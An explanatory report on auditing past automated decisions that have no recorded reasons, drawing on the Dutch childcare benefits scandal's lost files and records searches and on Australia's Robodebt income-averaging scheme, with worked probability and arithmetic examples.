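# Auditing past automated decisions when no reasons were recorded

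## What a reviewer must judge when no reasons were recorded

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person, or that an official makes using a system's output. Benefit offices, tax authorities, lenders and employers make such decisions in large numbers. Sometimes a court, an auditor or a compensation office has to judge one of them years later and finds that nobody recorded the reasons for it.

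In *Parents now living abroad*, the Dutch recovery programme Herstel Toeslagen tells parents whose childcare benefit ended between 2005 and 2019, and who do not know why, that they may have a right to support. Suppose one such parent's file holds a result (benefit set to nil) and an entry in a mailing log. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the state secretary in charge of the recovery, explains that the log proves only that a standard letter was sent. It does not show whether or how the parent answered. A reviewer therefore knows what the office decided and what it cost the parent, but not whether any official looked at the parent's circumstances first.

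Many families are in a similar position. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) reports that 69,577 parents had registered with the recovery operation by 31 December 2025, and that assessors had found 43,753 of them harmed. The assessors look for five faults: stopping the benefit without an individual assessment, demanding too broad a set of documents, running a zero-tolerance investigation, failing to ask for missing information, and refusing or cutting the benefit over the smallest irregularity. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reported a newspaper investigation's finding that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. The state secretary called that account incorrect and incomplete.

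Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare. Its claims reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the banking supervisor APRA. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which treats a year's income as if the person had earned it evenly. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a public inquiry, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, there were more than 500,000 victims, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023. In 2020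 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging.

### The parts of a decision

In a review, a decision is a result that changes somebody's position, such as the end of a benefit or a new debt. The decision rule is whatever connects the facts to the result, which may be a statute, program code, an official's working instructions or the numerical weights of a trained model. Input data are the information about the person that was fed into the rule, whether or not it was true.

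A contemporaneous record is one that a person or system made at the time of the decision and that shows the decision's inputs, rule or reasons. The reasoning trace is the part of that record that shows how the decision-maker, human or machine, got from the inputs to the result. The log entry in the Dutch parent's file dates from the time of the decision, so it is a contemporaneous record of a sort, but the file has no reasoning trace. The wider term "surviving records" covers any evidence that still exists at the time of the review, including bank statements and old letters that nobody kept with a review in mind.

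Several systems can also contribute to one decision. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, describe decisions as pipelines in which one system's output becomes the next one's input, often in another organisation, and observe that the data usually can't be followed across organisational boundaries. A reviewer may then have a good trace for one system and none for the system before it.

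### Four kinds of gap

Reasons sometimes go unrecorded because the people who build and run a system do not think to record how the organisation around it works, perhaps not realising that anyone will need to know. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) call this "unwitting opacity" in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. For example, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe (2025) found in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* that several divisions of the Dutch tax authority entered and updated risk signals in one central database under different standards, which made it hard for caseworkers to work out who had registered a signal, changed it or acted on it. Searching the records will not recover a reason that nobody wrote down, but the reviewer still has the result, its effects (letters, payments, debt collection), the general instructions of the period and people's memories.

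Records that were destroyed, as some of the Dutch benefit files were, usually leave traces elsewhere, unlike records that were never made. These traces may include a file number in an index, a retention schedule, a reference in a later letter, or a copy kept by the recipient. A reviewer can often use them to work out what sort of document is missing, and whether it was destroyed in a routine clear-out or after somebody had asked for it.

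Other records exist in full, but the reviewer does not have them, either because nobody has found them or because the holder will not hand them over. Kiddie.nl's *Tax Authority Discovers Data Vault Containing Millions of Unexamined Files*, an item on a childcare website and so a weak source, reports that previously undiscovered records turned up in the Dutch case. Cobbe and colleagues give an example of refusal from Australia, where an applicant could not learn how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies because a third party owned the system as intellectual property. The remedy is a better search or a legal order, and the main risk is that the reviewer gives up and treats the record as lost.

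Finally, an agency may overwrite the record by saving a retrained model, edited code or a client's corrected income field over the old version. This gap is easy to miss because the system still works and the file still looks complete, even though they no longer match what existed when the decision was made. A reviewer who runs the old case through the present model learns only what the agency would decide today. Backups, stored outputs and notes on how developers trained the earlier version may survive, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that details like the model type and its training settings make some degree of reconstruction possible.

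### Four tests of a sound decision

A sound decision passes four separate tests: it is lawful, correct on the facts, reasonable given what the decision-maker knew or could have known, and free of unjustified unequal treatment.

A decision can pass some of these tests and fail others, as an invented case shows. Suppose the law grants a benefit only for hours at a registered nursery. A nursery mistypes its annual return and reports no hours for a mother who in fact used a hundred a month. The office writes to her twice and gets no answer, because she has moved without telling it, and then stops the benefit as the statute allows. The decision is lawful and looks reasonable on the papers the office had, but it is wrong because she was entitled to the money. Suppose also that the office received forty such returns that year and followed up only the ones that concerned parents with a foreign nationality.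 The decision then fails the test of equal treatment as well, even though nothing in the mother's own file has changed.

The tests need different evidence, so missing records affect them differently. A reviewer can often judge whether a rule was lawful from the statute and the program code, without opening any case files. The nursery's invoices may establish the true facts even if the office never saw them. Equal treatment depends on data about other people. Reasonableness is the hardest to test without a reasoning trace, because it depends on what information the office had and how it interpreted that information. Courts do not apply all four tests. English judges, as Cobbe and colleagues explain, mostly examine whether the process was proper rather than the merits of the decision, and English administrative law contains no general duty to give reasons.

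To judge whether a decision was reasonable, the reviewer applies an ex ante standard, considering only what the office knew or could have known when it made the decision. What it could have known is hard to define, because with enough effort it could have known almost anything. One telephone call to the nursery, for example, would have exposed the typing error. The reviewer therefore has to decide how much checking was reasonable at the time, given the staff, the tools and the sums at stake, ideally before learning how the case turned out. People who know the result tend to think it was more predictable than it was (hindsight bias) and to judge the decision by its consequences (outcome bias). The ex ante standard does not apply to the test of factual correctness, for which the reviewer should use all the evidence, however late it arrived.

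### Systems that decide and systems that select

Some systems make the decision, while others list people for staff to look into. Robodebt was close to the first kind, since averaging generated the debt itself. The Dutch risk models were of the second kind and referred people to caseworkers for a personal check. The difference matters in European data protection law because, as Cobbe and colleagues note, its stricter standards for automated decisions cover only those that a system makes on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

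When a system selects people for a caseworker to check, a reviewer must examine both the selection and the check. This requires a record of why the system picked the person and what the caseworker then did. Because a selection can't be factually wrong in the way a debt can, the reviewer judges whether the grounds for it were defensible and whether the check was fair.

The two decisions can also distort each other. Enbergs and colleagues describe a tick-box labelled "1x1" in the Dutch files, which marked a person for further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been given a different explanation and took a tick to mean proven fraud, which disqualified a person from a personal payment plan. A reviewer who finds the tick today without the instructions that explain it could easily make the same mistake.

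### What a full record would hold

All these cases lack what Cobbe and colleagues call reviewability. A process is reviewable if the people responsible for it keep the records that a later assessor will need, at every stage from the first plan for the system to the audits of its results. Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages, and the right-hand column below shows how each applies to the Dutch parent.

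| Stage | Steps | Records that would help the parent's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | The purpose and legal basis of the system; contracts that oblige suppliers to give auditors information |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | The personal characteristics that developers chose or rejected as inputs; the model's version and settings; test results |
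| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The parent's input data and score; what the caseworker saw; who decided; the letters and debts that followed |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Earlier audits and the agency's response; what the agency released, and to whom |

For the decision-making stage, Cobbe and colleagues insist on a record of what actually happened, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual. They do not recommend keeping everything, since vast logs invade privacy and can make the relevant entry hard to find. A patchy record, however, may lead a reviewer to examine the wrong part of the process.

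Their framework covers the whole process but does not specify what the record of a single decision should contain. Brandes (2026) addresses this in *Record Sufficiency*, defining a record as sufficient if it is true and if somebody who consults nothing except that record and its cited sources is able to explain the result, judge how far to rely on it, derive it again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it.

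Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. A reader needs to know what somebody claimed, why the matter was still open, who decided, what material they used, which rule they applied, and what the result was. The record should also state what the result does not establish, what must stay true for it to hold, whether anyone can repeat the decision, and where and on what grounds to contest it. The Dutch parent's file contains the answer to perhaps one of these questions.

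A sufficient record does not guarantee a good decision. In one of Brandes's constructed examples, a system takes a rule for changes made after a medical trial began and applies it to a change made before then. The record is truthful and lists both dates, so anyone who applies the rule again will find the error. In a more worrying example, Brandes rewrote a true record so that a dissenting vote became agreement, and the false version read well and passed every automated check. A reviewer could detect the change only by checking a log kept by somebody else. A record written long after the decision raises a similar problem, because even if it is accurate, a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

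Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in a public EU database after restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, and none of the 25 indicated whether anyone could repeat the decision. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with the French word for "empty". These results suggest that a legal duty to fill in a form does not by itself make platforms give reasons. However, the sample is small, nearly all of it comes from one day, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the coding.

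Software can keep better records if its designers plan for it. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes a prototype that records each choice an AI agent system makes, along with the versions of the policies it applied and the options it rejected. These records were enough to answer all six of Chernov's own audit questions, while an ordinary log was enough to answer two. This approach helps with future decisions, but it can't recover the reasons for past ones, such as the decision to stop the parent's benefit in 2012.

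### Weighing what is left

Without a sufficient record, a reviewer has to build a case out of fragments and needs some way to say how much each is worth. The likelihood ratio is the usual measure. It states how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that no official assessed the parent's case individually, and the evidence is that the file contains no assessment note. If such a note is missing from 90% of the cases that nobody assessed and from 30% of the cases that somebody did, then:

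likelihood ratio = 0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3

A reviewer who thought the claim as likely as not beforehand (odds of 1 to 1) should now put the odds at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The percentages behind this calculation are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often officials in that office left out the note in cases they did assess. If they left it out in 90% of those cases, the ratio falls to 1 and the missing note is not evidence either way. The reviewer therefore has to find out how reliably the office kept its files in the year in question before drawing any conclusion from a gap in one.

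## Finding and testing the records that survive

A reviewer learns how reliably an office kept its files by listing every system involved in the decision, recovering what each one still holds, comparing different departments' registers, and noting what remains unknown. The Dutch benefits office is an unusually good case to study because archive inspectors, government auditors and an accountancy firm have each examined part of its records.

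### Listing the systems

The Inspectie Overheidsinformatie en Erfgoed, which supervises government archives, examined the benefits office's record-keeping between 2013 and 2020. It found in *De informatiehuishouding van Toeslagen* (2021) that the office did not keep a file on each parent, which would be the obvious place to begin an audit. The office had two main systems, one for granting and paying benefits and one for storing incoming and outgoing letters. Both filed everything under a person's citizen number.

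That arrangement caused no trouble for most of the six million households the office served each year. It broke down when an official took up a case by hand, because neither system was suited to working papers. Staff saved documents for these cases, which were the most likely to end in a dispute, in small applications built by their own departments, on shared and personal network drives, in mailboxes and, in one instance, on paper. Finding everything about one parent could mean looking in at least 11 places. Putting together a complete file took about 400 hours at first, including time spent blacking out confidential details.

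The office also ran group investigations of childminding agencies that it suspected of helping people commit fraud. A system that files by citizen number cannot file a document about an agency and all its customers, so staff saved these papers on the network drives too. Departments gave the same investigation different names, so a search under one name would miss documents saved under another. A reviewer's list should therefore include every name used for each investigation as well as the systems. For each system, the list should also state who kept it, which years it covers, how to search it, and when the office was due to destroy its contents.

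The benefits office was part of the tax administration until 2021. In 2015 the administration's own record-keeping department gave the office's managers a set of serious findings, and they acted on almost none of them. The inspectorate recommended an inventory of all digital records connected with the scandal, partly to reduce the chance that "new" documents would turn up unexpectedly.

### How the office lost about 9,000 appeal files

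In June 2020 a staff member asked Doc-Direkt, the government's storage service, for a 2012 appeal file that the recovery organisation needed. Doc-Direkt answered that it had destroyed the file under the normal procedure. Officials soon established that all the paper appeal files archived between 2009 and 2012 were gone. *Voortijdige vernietiging beroepsdossiers* (2020), a set of internal notes for the state secretary from the Ministerie van Financiën, records the loss of 144 files in 2014, 1,707 in 2019 and 7,087 in 2020.

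Dutch government bodies follow official schedules that set how long they must keep each type of record. The benefits office at first had no schedule and borrowed the tax administration's. Benefits staff sent appeal files to the central archive on a tax form with the code 9999, which meant "keep indefinitely". The tax administration later replaced that code with a period of seven years and applied the change to files already in storage. Nobody involved the benefits office, and the managers who approved the new schedule probably did not realise that it affected benefit files. In September 2015 the benefits office got its own schedule, which required it to keep files for 12 years after the benefit lapsed. Staff corrected the period for the digital archive but not for the paper one.

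The files should have survived even under the tax schedule, because its seven-year retention period began only when an official reported that a file was no longer in active use, and the benefits office never made such reports. But somebody had entered seven years in the storage system, and in July 2020 officials were still trying to find out who. They also had no explanation for the 144 files lost in 2014. The department that first accepted benefit files on a tax form had merged into Doc-Direkt in 2011, and nobody could trace who had decided to accept them.

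A last check also failed. Doc-Direkt sent the tax administration a list of the files due for destruction, but the benefit files on it looked like tax files. A department head signed the destruction order on 5 November 2019, and the storage staff, who worked from box numbers, carried it out in April 2020. Between those dates, the government sent parliament a list of 15,085 childcare benefit appeals, 4,468 of which parents had withdrawn. Member of parliament Pieter Omtzigt said it looked as though the office had often given in just before a hearing so that no court could rule against it. The appeal files would have been the best evidence for testing this, and most of them still existed when parliament received the list.

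Some of the contents survived elsewhere. The office's systems still held the applications and benefit decisions, the files from the objection stage before the appeal had survived, and the office had stored court rulings digitally since 2012. The office could not reconstruct the rest from its own records. Post from the courts had gone unopened to the appeals department, where nobody scanned it. Statements of defence, notes for hearings and the office's reasoned decisions on appeals had existed only on paper. Officials thought stray copies might remain, but they could not tell whether a copy was complete or was the version the office had sent. They planned to ask the Council for the Judiciary whether the courts had kept anything.

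In many of these cases, the lost papers were the closest thing to a record of the office's reasoning, because the office had to explain its decision to a judge in a statement of defence. Without them, a reviewer has much less evidence for judging whether the decision was reasonable. The ministry proposed to give parents who lost evidence in this way the benefit of the doubt.

### Checking one register against another

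A more common gap was a missing request letter. Under the compensation rules, the recovery organisation had to show that the office had asked a parent for information at least twice before stopping or cutting the benefit for lack of a reply. If it could not show this, the organisation could presume that the office had treated the parent with bias. In 2024 staff pointed out a database of outgoing letters and incoming replies that the organisation had not been using. Before using it, the organisation asked the government's internal auditors, the Auditdienst Rijk, to test it. They reported the results in *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties* (2026).

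The auditors examined one benefit year for each of 130 parents who had received compensation for presumed bias. In 124 cases, the recovery organisation had paid because it could not show an adequate request for information. The other six parents had said they replied, but nobody could find their replies. The database held entries for all 130 request letters and for 129 first reminders. The remaining parent had sent an incomplete answer and instead received a letter listing what was missing.

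The reliability of a database entry depends on the process that produced it, so the auditors reconstructed how the letters were sent. Each year the benefits office selected parents whose nursery had reported nothing, or had reported costs that differed from the parent's own figures by more than a set amount. Another department added addresses from the population register. The benefits office approved a trial batch and then ordered the mailing. Staff in a secured room printed the letters and put them in envelopes, counted the batches, signed them off in a separate SAP system and reported them ready. Much of the paperwork from these steps still existed.

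| Register | Request letters found (of 130) | First reminders found (of 129) | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the database | 130 | 129 | The date on the parent's letter |
| Order to send | 130 | 129 | The parent's number was on the mailing list |
| Batch sign-off in SAP | 118 | 117 | The batch was complete and in envelopes |
| Notice that the batch was ready | 120 | 129 | The batch was ready for the post |

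The benefits office entered its own orders in the database, so the agreement between the top two rows is limited evidence. The counts of sign-offs and notices are stronger evidence because they came from the printing and mailing process, which other staff ran. Anyone who later invented database entries would have had to alter those counts too, and the auditors found that the totals matched almost exactly in every year.

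The gaps in the lower rows cover whole groups of letters. The sign-offs are missing for every 2007 reminder and every 2008 request letter in the sample, and the notices are missing for every 2013 request letter. This suggests that somebody lost or never made the paperwork for a mailing, rather than that individual parents dropped out of it. No group lacks both documents, so each of the 259 letters has at least one confirmation from the mailing side.

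This evidence has limits. The database logs dates but not the text of the letters, although these were standard letters with a code. The sign-offs cover batches rather than individual envelopes. The records end in the mail room, where the letters waited for the postal service, so they do not prove delivery. The auditors found no letters returned as undeliverable for any of the 130 parents, which makes delivery more likely, but letters delivered to the wrong address are not always returned.

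The auditors also could not establish who had been able to change the database between 2007 and 2019, because the office had discarded its old access records. In October 2025, 15 employees could change entries. Eleven of them could also use special software to change the date of the last edit, and no one could trace any edit to a person. The auditors saw no reason to suspect tampering, but they were only reporting facts and gave no formal assurance.

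The database is a weaker guide to what parents sent back. It showed a reply from ten of the 124 parents. Some of the others supplied information after a second reminder or after the final decision, when the office had closed the database for that year and handled post by hand. For the six parents who said they had replied, the auditors searched the database and three other systems and found nothing from within the deadline. Two employees had keyed in each reply separately, which guards against typing errors but not against an envelope being lost before anyone scanned it, so the six parents may still be right.

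The auditors also found evidence they had not been asked to collect. About a third of the 130 parents had said that they responded to letters from the office, which implies that at least some letters had arrived. Fifty-six had lodged an objection for the year in question. Slightly over half of those objections ended with the parent still owing money, €4,000 on average. The auditors suggested that the recovery organisation investigate both groups further.

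None of this settles whether the 130 parents deserved compensation. The office may have sent both letters and still treated a parent unfairly in another way, for example by demanding too many documents. The sample also can't show how common such cases are, because the auditors took ten to twelve parents from each year up to 2017, regardless of how many the organisation had compensated for that year. For a single parent, a reviewer may write only that the office ordered a standard request on a certain date and that the batch was ready for posting.

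### What a missing letter is worth

Before the database came to light, the recovery organisation had only the gap in the file. Suppose that a reviewer in that position thinks there is a 10% chance that the office never sent a parent any letter. Suppose also that copies of 30% of the letters it did send are missing from the files. Out of 1,000 such parents, 100 were sent nothing, and none of their files contains a letter. The other 900 were sent one, but 270 of their files lack it. For a parent whose file has no letter, the chance that the office sent none is:

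100 ÷ (100 + 270) = 0.27, or about 27%

The missing copy nearly triples the chance that the office never sent a letter, but it is still much more likely that the office sent one and the copy was lost.

As with a missing assessment note, the chance depends mostly on how often the office failed to keep a copy, here 30% of the time. If only 2% of copies were missing, the chance would rise to about 85%. The rate of missing copies can differ from year to year within one office. According to the Auditdienst Rijk, the benefits office put its letters in parents' files from 2018, so a missing letter means far more in a file from that year than in one from 2010.

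The 130 audited cases cannot show what percentage of sent letters are in the files, because the auditors chose parents whose compensation depended on missing letters or replies. A reviewer would need to sample letters recorded as sent in another register, such as the mailing database, and count how many are in the files.

A second missing document does not always strengthen the evidence from the first, and reviewers who count each one as independent evidence will overstate their case. Suppose the office either sent both a request and a reminder or sent neither, and the file contains neither. If copies went missing independently, the office would have lost both copies for only 9% of the parents who were sent both letters, and the chance that it sent nothing would rise to 55%. If the office kept the two copies together and lost them together, the chance would remain at 27%.

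An entry in the mailing database, by contrast, makes it more likely that the office sent a letter. Suppose 98% of parents who were sent a letter have an entry, and so do 1% of those who were not, by mistake. Among the 370 parents with no letter in the file, about 265 were sent one and have an entry, while one has an entry but was not sent a letter. For a parent with an entry but no letter in the file, the chance that the office sent nothing is therefore below half a percent. The 1% is a guess, and the auditors' findings about who could edit the database are a reason not to set it at zero.

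### A search that skipped 64 million files

Like an empty file, an empty search result is evidence only to the extent that the search would have found the document if it existed. The Dutch tax administration learned this from its "datakluis", or data vault, a closed store of at least 64 million files. The government had told parliament about the store twice in 2019, as it acknowledged in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament of 15 April. Some press accounts nevertheless described the contents as previously undiscovered.

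The tax administration had fallen behind in deleting old personal data, which European data protection law required, and did not yet know which files the archive law obliged it to keep. It therefore moved old files from its shared drives to storage that staff could not open. BDO (2026), the accountancy firm that the ministry hired to reconstruct events, found that software had picked the files by general criteria, such as the date of the last change, without anyone judging their contents. The software replaced each file with a small HTML page containing a link through which staff could ask for the document back.

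In 2022 the tax administration had to collect documents for a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services. It searched Word, Excel, PowerPoint, PDF and plain text files but not HTML, so it missed all the small pages that pointed to the store. Counting the file types left out of the search would probably have revealed these pages. The tax administration also had not searched the store for the earlier parliamentary questioning of officials about childcare benefits or for its own work on the register of fraud signals.

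BDO found that staff had asked several times whether the search included the store, but found no record of an answer. Many of their colleagues had never heard of the store, each directorate was responsible for delivering its own documents, and no instruction mentioned the store as a source.

BDO also described a separate closed store containing the mailboxes and drives of 1,020 employees who had worked on benefits. Staff secured this material in May 2020, after the ministry had filed a criminal complaint against its own tax administration, so that nothing would be lost before prosecutors asked for it. BDO found no sign that anyone did anything further with it. The 2022 search also missed it, and the office had not put it on any list that a later searcher would consult.

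The store came to attention again in July 2025, when archive staff noticed folder names that seemed relevant to the inquiry. By the end of that year, two samples had confirmed that it held documents the inquiry should have received. Parliament learned of this in April 2026.

Replying for the government on 18 August, Eerenberg and Palmen-Schlangen (2026) said in *Antwoord Kamervragen over datakluis* that they had no indication that anyone had meant to withhold information from the inquiry. The two state secretaries acknowledged that an employee had asked about the store twice in June 2022, and said that attention at the time was mainly on meeting the inquiry's deadlines. They apologised for telling parliament so late.

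The history of the store supports them up to a point. Someone who wanted to hide files would be unlikely to tell parliament where they were and leave a link to every document. This helps explain why the tax administration built the store in 2019, but not why nobody followed up the questions of 2022. An overworked search team would explain those unanswered emails about as well as a decision to ignore them would. BDO's report doesn't show which explanation is right. The firm interviewed 29 people who took part voluntarily, relied largely on documents that the ministry and the interviewees supplied, and drew no conclusions about anyone's conduct. The lack of any sign of intent in such material is weak evidence that there was none.

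The reply did not satisfy everyone. Parents and business owners filed a criminal complaint against officials over withheld evidence (Nieuws.nl, *Aangifte over datakluis*, 2026). Opposition parties were unhappy with the ministry's plans for further research (Nieuws.nl, *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis*, 10 September 2026). In the same debate, Eerenberg declined to report officials to the police unless it became certain they had acted on purpose (Nieuws.nl, *Eerenberg*, 2026). Later that month, Moinat proposed that an independent firm list all the closed data stores at the finance ministry (*Gewijzigde motie van het lid Moinat over een inventarisatie*, 2026). On 4 December, the government sent a letter announcing a first release of documents about whether officials had shared files from the store (1848.nl, *Openbaarmaking van documenten over de datakluis*, 2026). A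 companion letter on 1848.nl covered documents about when parliament was told.

It is still uncertain what the store means for individual parents. Its files came from shared drives and not from the systems that hold benefit data, although Eerenberg and Palmen-Schlangen could not rule out that it contains copies from those systems. Officials also kept working papers on shared drives for cases they handled by hand, so the store may contain an explanation of why some parent lost a benefit. BDO noted that the store has detailed logs of where each file came from, which should help to match loose documents to cases. In August the tax administration was still building an index, and no full inventory existed. Eerenberg and Palmen (2026) promised people access to their own records and said that the discovery would not affect earlier decisions to recognise parents as victims. Until the index is finished,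 a reviewer who finds no reasons for a decision should list the places searched and say that the datakluis was not searched.

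## Judging the rule itself: income averaging in Robodebt

A reviewer can sometimes judge a decision without the missing papers, when the rule behind it is known and simple enough to check by hand. Robodebt's central calculation was a division, so anyone who knows which figures went into it and what the law required instead can show that the method could not prove a debt.

### From the tax record to the debt notice

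Deanna Amato, a former student, sued the Australian government in 2019 over a welfare debt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which the two sides finalised before the hearing, describes step by step how the process worked in 2017 and 2018.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink program, first obtained tax office figures for what employers had paid a recipient in a past financial year. It added up the pay from every employer the person had worked for while on benefit, and multiplied the total by the share of the year spent on benefit. For someone on benefit for three months, it counted a quarter of the year's pay. If the result differed from the income the person had reported to Centrelink, the department sent a registered letter to their last known address, warning that it might apply the tax office's figures to their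 record.

If the post office confirmed delivery and the person did not respond within 28 days, a compliance officer took over. The officer divided the pay evenly over the fortnights of the job, treated each share as that fortnight's actual income, and calculated the benefit the person should have received. If this produced a debt of more than A$50, the officer checked the file for an explanation and tried twice to reach the person by phone. If neither helped, the officer had to treat the calculation as accurate enough to support a debt. The department could then add a penalty and have the tax office take the money from the person's next tax refund.

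The instructions also told officers not to rely on the income the person had reported at the time, unless they could verify it by talking to them. Those fortnightly reports were often the only record made at the time of when the person had earned the money. The department had some reason for caution, because recipients had a motive to report too little. But it instead used a total that came with the start and end dates of a job and had no breakdown by fortnight.

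Whiteford (2021) explains in *Debt by design* that officers had previously examined each discrepancy and collected records from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to supply better evidence themselves by producing payslips, some dating back to 2010. More than half of the reviews that ended in a debt between 2016 and 2019 concerned people who no longer received benefits, and many of them had not kept their address up to date. The number of these interventions rose from 20,000 in 2015–16 to nearly 800,000 the following year.

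Amato was one of the people the letters did not reach. She had worked at a café throughout the 2011–12 financial year, started full-time study in February 2012 and qualified for Austudy, a student benefit, from 21 March. The department wrote to her in 2017 at an address she had left three years earlier. At 8.21 am on 27 February 2018, an officer ran the provisional calculation, and three minutes later left her a telephone message. Another message followed the next morning, and less than an hour later an officer used her pay for the whole year, A$24,811, to work out what she should have received during her 14 weeks on benefit. Amato found out about the debt when the tax office kept her refund of about A$1,700.

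This record is excellent by the standards of the Dutch files. It has the input data, the time of each call, the instructions in force and the boxes the officer ticked to confirm the checks. A reviewer who checked only whether the officer had followed the procedure might have found nothing wrong.

### What the division does to a year's income

A simplified income test is enough to show the fault. Suppose a benefit is worth $500 a fortnight. The first $100 of income in a fortnight has no effect (the "free area"), and every dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents (the "taper"). The benefit reaches zero at an income of $1,100.

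Someone earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims nothing. The work then dries up, and for the other 13 fortnights the person earns nothing and rightly draws $500 each time. The employer reports $26,000 for a job that lasted the full year. Averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including those without any work:

reduction per fortnight = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450

false debt = 13 × $450 = $5,850

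The department would demand back $5,850 of the $6,500 it had correctly paid.

A second person has the same tax total and the same 13 payments, but earned the $2,000 a fortnight while on benefit, hid it, and earned nothing for the rest of the year. This person was entitled to no benefit and owes the full $6,500. Averaging again gives a debt of $5,850. The annual total is compatible with any debt from zero to $6,500, depending on when the person earned the money, and the calculation includes no information about timing.

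Averaging is not always wrong. If someone earns exactly the same amount every fortnight, the average is the true figure. It also gives the right total under a weaker pair of conditions: the person drew benefit in every fortnight that goes into the average, and every fortnight's income lies on the same straight segment of the income test. On such a segment, the benefit equals *a* − *k* × income, where *a* and *k* are fixed numbers. (Between $100 and $1,100 in the example, *a* is 550 and *k* is 0.5.) For *n* fortnights with incomes *y*₁ to *y*ₙ and an average of *ȳ*, the benefit due is:

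(*a* − *ky*₁) + … + (*a* − *ky*ₙ) = *na* − *k*(*y*₁ + … + *y*ₙ) = *n*(*a* − *kȳ*)

Averaging produces the last expression. The first condition matters because the average otherwise includes income from fortnights off benefit, as in the $5,850 example. The second matters because the slope of the test changes at $100 and at $1,100. The table below shows a person who draws benefit in two successive fortnights, reports honestly and receives the correct amount.

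| Income in the two fortnights | Benefit actually due | Benefit due according to averaging | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 and $700 | $400 + $200 = $600 | $300 + $300 = $600 | None in total |
| $0 and $200 | $500 + $450 = $950 | $500 + $500 = $1,000 | False underpayment of $50 |
| $500 and $1,500 | $300 + $0 = $300 | $50 + $50 = $100 | False debt of $200 |

Averaging across the lower corner favours the recipient, and averaging across the upper corner works against them. Even in the first row, the result is correct only if the office offsets one fortnight against the other. On the averaged figures, the person was overpaid $100 in the first fortnight and underpaid $100 in the second, so an office that reclaimed the overpayment and ignored the underpayment would create a false debt of $100.

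### How often real incomes vary

Auditors can use statistics to find out how many recipients met these conditions without opening individual files. Whiteford cites official figures showing that in 2018, pay varied from one pay period to the next for about a quarter of all Australian employees and 51% of casual employees. Students were especially likely to meet the conditions because the academic year starts in the middle of the tax year.

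Whiteford later analysed the government's benefit data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results on the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy. The data covered people who received the main working-age and student payments between 2010–11 and 2018–19. Among those who had earnings, fewer than 3% of people on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, compared with around 5% of those on the unemployment benefit Newstart or on Austudy, and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Of the people whose income varied, over 90% had periods when it differed from their average by more than $100 a fortnight, and over 80% had periods when it differed by more than $200.

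These figures show that the assumption behind the calculation was false for nearly everyone with earnings. They matter for the ex ante standard because the government held the data and could have checked the assumption before it sent the first letter. They don't give the size of the average error, because an income can vary by $200 and stay on one segment of the test, and because the data describe recipients in general rather than the people who got a debt notice.

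### What the courts and the Royal Commission found

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in five cases between April and September 2017 that Centrelink could not enforce a debt if its only evidence for a short period was the person's annual income. The scheme continued for two more years. Whiteford describes a court case brought by a woman named Masterton. Within a week of the filing, Centrelink cut her debt from more than A$3,700 to about A$600. It then accepted her original income reports and dropped the rest, which left the judge nothing to decide.

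Amato's case went further because the government refused to pay interest on the money it had taken. After she sued, Centrelink asked her employer for her pay records and reduced a demand of more than A$3,200 to A$1.48. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported that, days before the hearing, the government conceded that the debt, the 10% penalty and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful. Justice Davies made the orders by consent on 27 November 2019.

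*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) identifies three legal faults in the scheme: it used an average in place of actual fortnightly income, reversed the burden of proof, and lacked evidence capable of supporting a debt. The lack of evidence made the decisions "irrational" in the legal sense, meaning that nothing before the decision-maker could have led to the conclusion. The same objection applies to every debt that rested on averaging alone, whatever the individual officer was thinking.

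Because the government conceded, no judge heard a contested argument about averaging in Amato's case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme came to the same view in 2023, finding that averaging, as the scheme used it, produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act. The preface to its report, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The Commission collected more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. It needed this evidence to find out who had known what and why the scheme survived so long, but not to see the fault in the arithmetic.

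A reviewer has to know the rule, however, and the department kept the workings of the scheme secret for as long as it could. Whiteford wrote about averaging as early as 2017 but thought Centrelink could not really be doing it. The Commission therefore recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine.

### Why the government cancelled every averaged debt

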